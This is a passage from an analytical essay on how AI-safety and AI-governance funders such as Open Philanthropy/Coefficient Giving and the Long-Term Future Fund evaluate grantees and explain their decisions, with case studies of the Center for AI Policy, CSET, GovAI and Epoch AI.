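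Even simple criteria leave room for judgment. Green-Lowe's biography of one of the three experienced staff mentions a trade association, a clerkship and an internship at two federal agencies, but no job in Congress. The Center also used outside lobbyists, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists several, including a former chief of staff to two members of the House. A scorer would have to decide whether to credit the Center with the experience of lobbyists it hired by the month.

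The score would usefully distinguish the Center from a group that had written papers about Congress without talking to anyone there. The edits are the best evidence, because each one required an office to change its own bill. But Green-Lowe couldn't publicly name the offices without breaching Washington etiquette, so an investigator would have to ask him privately and then call them, which a careful investigator would do even without a rubric.

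The score does not account for Open Philanthropy's main objection, which was about counterfactual impact. It also includes no points for the model bill, which Green-Lowe considers the Center's most important document, and no deductions for staff turnover or for meetings that leave an office less interested in the subject.

A more basic problem is that the criteria don't fit the Center's strategy. Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to act on any particular schedule. He wanted legislators to already know and trust the Center when a disaster or a mass movement made them want to pass a law. The meetings might have been excellent preparation for that, or aides might have forgotten them within a week. A funder would have to estimate which was more likely, and that estimate would affect its assessment of the Center far more than whether there were 200 meetings or 400.

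A rubric would be more useful for comparing advocacy groups with each other. If Open Philanthropy had scored the Center and four similar groups on the same criteria, it could have seen whether the Center's lobbying record really was weaker. It would also have had to explain any decision to fund a lower-scoring group instead.

### Conflicts of interest and shared opinions

Green-Lowe worried that friendships among researchers and grantmakers would influence decisions. Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that the case for a grant was sometimes difficult to separate from the relationships around it, which greatly increased the risk of bias. According to an LTFF manager, that fund's usual practice was that managers would definitely step aside from decisions involving a romantic partner, very probably for an employer or housemate, and probably for a close friend. They disclosed other relationships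 but could still take part in the decision.

These rules deal with obvious cases but still allow people who admire each other's research to recommend each other for grants. Stricter rules would often exclude the people who know an applicant's work best, because in a small field they tend to be the applicant's colleagues. Scores could help a little, because a colleague can ask why a grantmaker gave a friend's group nine out of ten for its track record and a stranger's group six for a similar one.

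Some readers suspected a financial motive. One pointed out that many large funders have invested in AI companies or have close ties to people who have, which could make them reluctant to support groups that want to slow AI down. The reader wasn't confident that this explained the Center's difficulties, and some evidence counts against a simple financial motive. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and funded the Center anyway. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Knowing and liking people at AI companies could still bias funders in a subtler way, because they may sincerely find voluntary measures more promising than new laws.

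Another reader wondered whether press coverage had scared donors away. Articles such as Borderlon's portrayed the Center as a vehicle for tech billionaires, which could make any prominent donor a target. A funder with that concern might not want to state it in a rejection email, and would be even less likely to publish it as a scoring criterion.

Funders also fund one another. In 2024, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $1.2 million from Tallinn for Longview and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Green-Lowe lists eight funders and individuals who turned the Center down, and says some had simply heard from third parties that it wasn't a good use of money. These rejections may not have been independent, though the funding ties aren't evidence that anyone coordinated against the Center.

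The Center had benefited from the same informality a year earlier. A donor who gives six figures after a half-hour call is probably relying on reputation too. A careful rubric in 2024 might have stopped the Center from growing to a size it couldn't sustain. If evaluators scored applicants before hearing what other funders thought, reputation would do less to help or hurt them.

### What an explanation costs

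Funders' most practical objection is that they don't have the time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Grantmakers who spend time explaining rejections have less time to find good projects.

Green-Lowe replied that large funders could easily afford to hire more people. Foundations typically spend 11–15% of their budgets on administration. For a funder giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, a twentieth of such an administrative budget would be about $600,000, enough to pay a couple of full-time staff to write and explain rubrics. A commenter familiar with the LTFF's hiring answered that money wasn't the main constraint. Few competent people want to make grants full-time, and assessing someone's judgment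 takes a funder about as long whether that person will work ten hours a week or forty. Green-Lowe suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations and leaving the technical questions to part-time advisers, which seems worth trying.

Brief feedback might not take much staff time. If the LTFF had spent half an hour explaining each of the 513 rejections it made after detailed consideration, the work would have taken about 256 hours, or a little over six weeks full-time. That is a lot for a fund with mostly part-time managers, but Coefficient could limit feedback to applicants who reach a full investigation. By then, its staff have already written down their doubts for their managers.

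Green-Lowe would have accepted less feedback if the criteria had been clear in advance. A funder could reasonably give an organisation with ten salaries to pay a sentence on each criterion and say which one decided the matter. Open Philanthropy could have explained what it meant by political aptitude and what the Center had done to raise doubts about it. It would have had to leave out anything an aide had said in confidence, and to accept that the applicant might publish the explanation, as Green-Lowe did.

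## Have evaluations led funders to cut or move money?

The emails the Center for AI Policy received are unusual because funders rarely explain in public why they won't support a group. Outsiders mostly have to infer from grant histories whether evaluations affect funding. Funding can fall because the funder judged the group's work to be poor, but also because the funder has less money to give, has a new strategy, or has donors who no longer want to pay for that kind of work.

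To show that an evaluation caused a cut, an outsider needs a dated finding about the grantee, a later fall in its funding, and no better explanation for the fall. The date matters because a funder that has already decided to leave can easily find faults afterwards. Comparing the grantee with similar ones can help rule out other explanations. If a funder drops only one of ten similar think tanks, the reason is likely something about that think tank, whereas the reason for dropping all ten probably lies with the funder.

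### A cut that passes the test

Open Philanthropy's grant for Haitian farm workers is a case where an evaluation led a funder to end its support. The grant placed 58 people against a goal of 150, and Davis wrote that Open Philanthropy decided not to renew it "largely on this basis". Davis did not mention a shortage of money or a change of strategy.

Even in this case, Open Philanthropy was giving up on an idea at least as much as on an organisation, because the problems lay largely with demand and visas. Two farms later obtained visas on their own, which suggests that it may have judged too soon. But the grantee had to get a set number of people into jobs within a season, and those jobs were the benefit the grant was meant to produce. Few policy groups could offer a funder such a clear measure.

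Good results also led to more money. Fed Up, a campaign aimed at the US Federal Reserve, formed partnerships in all 12 cities with a regional Federal Reserve Bank and met 10 of the 12 banks' presidents. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for 2016 because of this record, and again for 2017. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to act on much weaker evidence for an advocacy group than a count of people in jobs.

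No funder appears to have published a comparable case of an evaluation leading it to cut or move an AI governance grantee's funding. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published its planned assessment of OpenAI, and it gave no reason for its exit grant to FABRIC, which worked on field-building. The Center for AI Policy did receive a dated judgment, but Open Philanthropy also told it that money for lobbying groups was scarce.

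The lack of published cases is weak evidence that there were none. A funder has little reason to embarrass a group it has dropped, and the group has even less reason to publicize a bad review. Muehlhauser wrote in a comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees, but he didn't name them. Judgments like these may well have cost groups money at Coefficient without any public record.

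### CSET: a large increase, then a gap

Open Philanthropy launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, far more than most policy groups received. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the decision at length. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that these circles respected the founding director, Jason Matheny. They worried that advice on AI might be premature, or that CSET might draw attention to AI and prompt harmful early regulation. They also wrote that they would need to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

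Matheny still led CSET when Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. By August Dewey Murdick had taken over, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million over three years, bringing the three grants to about $101.9 million. The first grant still had more than two years left, so Open Philanthropy could have waited to see how CSET did under its new director.

Staff may have reconsidered, as they had said they would, and decided that CSET would do well without Matheny. The only reason they published for the August grant was that it would "augment" the original support. CSET gave a fuller explanation, calling the grant a vote of confidence in its work and policy outcomes. It reported more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports, and former employees working at the National Security Council and in Congress. It also said the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations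 Committee had cited its research. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*).

These results match two of the goals in the 2019 write-up, which were to produce reports and briefings for policymakers and to prepare people for policy jobs. But Open Philanthropy had published no targets for either, so it is hard to say what would have counted as falling short. An evaluation probably did help CSET get more money, since a funder is unlikely to add $39 million without one. The public evidence for this comes almost entirely from CSET itself.

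CSET's later funding is harder to interpret. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient among the donors who gave during 2025. The largest were Craig Falls and Google.org, each listed as giving $1 million or more. If every donor gave the minimum for its listed range, CSET raised about $2.4 million that year. CSET's earlier figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 averages over $14 million a year.

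This could be an exit, but the dates suggest a more ordinary explanation. The 2021 money was meant to last through 2025, so CSET may not have needed a new gift that year. Helen Toner, a founding staff member who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, also became interim executive director in September 2025, and CSET used the change of leaders to review its strategy. A funder might sensibly wait for the outcome. Coefficient may also have been disappointed with CSET's work, but nobody has published such a finding, so the case fails the test. In September 2026 CSET's *Funding Policy* still listed Open Philanthropy first among its donors, but the list appears to combine gifts from all years, so it doesn't show whether the money has resumed.

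The Hewlett Foundation's cut to CSET's funding is easier to explain. The foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year, $2 million grant in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. In October 2024 Hewlett gave CSET $275,000 for one year, almost three-quarters less per year. Between the two grants, Hewlett ended its Cyber Initiative, which would probably have reduced CSET's funding however good its research was.

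### GovAI: steady growth without reasons

Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI has mostly grown. The table groups grants by award year. The amounts come mainly from Open Philanthropy's list and the dates from *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records. The last grant is listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

| Year of award | Purpose | Total |
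|---|---|---|
| 2020 | General support | $450,000 |
| 2021 | Field-building | $2,538,000 |
| 2022 | A workshop on computing power and AI strategy | $51,000 |
| 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 |
| 2024 | General support | $3,500,000 |
| 2025, to June | General support and field-building | $6,237,000 |

Adding $19,200 for a research assistant brings the total to about $15.8 million. The 2025 figure is a minimum because Good Ventures also mentions support in May of that year without giving an amount.

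Annual totals can look like cuts when funding has continued. Awards to GovAI fell by 98% from 2021 to 2022, but it had received its $2.5 million field-building grant in December 2021 and was presumably still spending it. The grants also cover different periods. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy made grants of $400,000 over two years (Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*) and $600,000 over three years (Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*). A fair comparison would spread each grant over its term, but Open Philanthropy didn't give a term for most of them.

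Open Philanthropy also changed the size of its 2023 grant to GovAI after making it. An earlier version of the grant's entry gave the amount as $1.5 million and noted that it had changed in March 2024, while the later list gives $3 million. Coefficient Giving tells new applicants that it may "top up" a grant early if there is clear evidence of success. The increase could have been a similar reward, or GovAI could have needed more money than it expected.

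None of these entries assesses GovAI's work. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (2024)*, which covers the $2.5 million grant in October 2024, states that GovAI conducts research on AI governance and helps build the research community. Open Philanthropy reused that sentence in November, and again in February 2025 for a grant of almost $3 million (Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*). A committee of Open Philanthropy's advisers on effective altruism grants handled the 2020 grant and referred readers to the pros and cons in past write-ups (Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*).

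So many renewals suggest that Open Philanthropy's staff were satisfied with GovAI's work, but don't show which results mattered or whether a worse year would have reduced its funding. The same is true of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which received a two-year grant of $11.5 million in 2025. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant entry, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, names the institute's subjects and its previous grant but none of its achievements.

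### When money runs short

Financial information from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) shows how much a shortage of money can change decisions. In the table, "desk rejections" are applications the fund turned down at first glance.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
| Average paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
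| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The acceptance rate fell by about half on either measure. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-run future. They estimated that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, about a month's spending. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar, and the money for them might not come.

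The two steps could account for nearly all of the fall. If the fund accepted 50% of applicants under its old bar, removing 28% of those would leave 36% of applicants. Delaying 40% of the rest would leave about 22%, close to the actual 23.7%. The match is partly luck, because the 50% includes some months under the higher bar, and Bergal expected to make several of the delayed grants later. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, and the additional ones may have been weaker, which would also lower the acceptance rate.

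Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund's bar for grants rose several more times, peaked around September 2023, and then fell back to roughly its early 2023 level as donations came in. Zhang had earlier published a list of hypothetical projects that the fund would narrowly reject, and now advised donors to treat them as projects it would narrowly accept.

A funding shortage can also change a funder's opinion of a grant that went well. In early 2022 Zhang recommended $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. By June 2023 Zhang thought the team was performing at or moderately above expectations, but was less sure what the grant was worth, partly because $200,000 had become harder to get.

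Much of the new money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of those companies therefore depends on their valuations too. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply, donors might have less to give, and some policy groups could lose grants for reasons unrelated to their work.

### When the strategy changes

Coefficient had hoped to keep its AI governance request for proposals (RFP) open indefinitely. When it closed the RFP in January 2026, it said it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected to keep increasing its giving to AI governance. Muehlhauser later wrote that the team "had to close this RFP" to free staff for work on gaps in the field, but would have preferred to do both.

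Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) had described the problem a few months earlier. For most of the activities he thought would help, neither Coefficient nor other funders received promising applications. He wanted to do more "active grantmaking", in which staff design a project, find someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than assessing applications and renewals.

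Muehlhauser's list of gaps included a better system for tracking and reporting AI incidents. The think tank with the incident-reporting rule would have been working on something Coefficient wanted, but after 25 January it would have had no open governance call to apply to. In September 2026 Coefficient opened another call, *Project Tailwind*, for people to found ambitious AI safety projects. That suits someone starting an organisation better than an existing think tank that needs two more salaries. Muehlhauser also listed policy work in neglected countries, which is close to what the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered to fund that autumn.

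The change did rest on a kind of evaluation. Muehlhauser thought Coefficient's earlier attempts at active grantmaking had been a great success. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger wrote that new organisations take far more work per dollar at first but can have more impact later. He acknowledged that they compete with existing grantees for grantmakers' time. Neither published a comparison between projects started through active grantmaking and those that came through the open call. A fair comparison would have to include the founders who failed and the staff time spent on searches that found nobody.

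### When donors' preferences change

A funder's staff may think highly of a group that their donors don't want to support. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Because these donors had different "preferences and limitations", the distribution of grants across causes reflected less and less what Open Philanthropy's leaders would have recommended if they could choose freely.

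In 2024, Good Ventures also narrowed the range of work it would fund. This may have caused cuts unrelated to performance, but Berger's general statement doesn't show which AI governance groups, if any, lost money as a result. To attribute a particular cut to Good Ventures' preferences, an outsider would want evidence that staff still rated the group above the funding bar and that similar groups lost support at about the same time.

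Berger also warned that Open Philanthropy's public grants database was becoming less accurate because it generally left out money that staff had advised other donors to give. He was considering whether to keep the database. If Good Ventures stopped funding a think tank and another donor replaced the money on the staff's advice, the think tank would disappear from the database even though its funding hadn't fallen. This is another reason to be careful about CSET, because its annual report would list a donor advised by Coefficient under the donor's own name.

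Donors' limits can loosen quickly too. In March 2025 Berger said Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders needed to give their money away in their lifetimes. A year later he wrote that it was eager to give faster.

### More money for the strongest grantees

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Muehlhauser said renewals now focused especially on expanding the best performers. If so, evaluations may currently have more influence on which grantees get much more money than on which lose funding.

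Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and whose data policymakers can use, is the best recent example of a funding increase. Its renewal grant, recommended by Muehlhauser and his colleague Catherine Brewer, is $68 million over three years. That is about $22.7 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four. Coefficient praised Epoch as a public source of truth about AI and said it was adding work on economics, but didn't say which past results had justified the increase.

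Growth in Coefficient's overall budget could also explain a larger grant. Suppose the think tank received $500,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2026, while the portfolio that funded it grew sixfold. Its grant would have doubled, but its share of the portfolio would have fallen by two-thirds. The smaller share could mean that the funder had found better groups, or that the think tank had no use for more money. An increase is better evidence of a good review when similar grantees with room to expand didn't get larger grants.

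Funders can say more about what changed their minds. In a write-up published by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka said he disagreed strongly with the direction of Alexander Turner's technical research on AI safety. But Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that had proved him partly wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Turner $30,000 in each of 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year, an increase that partly reflects a full-time salary. Readers of the write-up can see which evidence persuaded Habryka and disagree with him about it.

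Coefficient has meanwhile shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Speed is valuable if transformative AI is only a few years away, as Coefficient's leaders think it may be, but fewer people now have a chance to notice a weak case for a grant before the money goes out.

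Coefficient still turns down good proposals, and good groups can run short of money. When the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million each, Muehlhauser declined to discuss them individually but suggested some general reasons for such gaps. A group may want money from other donors to reduce its dependence on Coefficient. More money might do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding. Coefficient may have funded the group too recently to look at it again, or may not have got to it yet. An outsider who sees only that a grant has ended can't tell whether the cause was one of these or a bad review.
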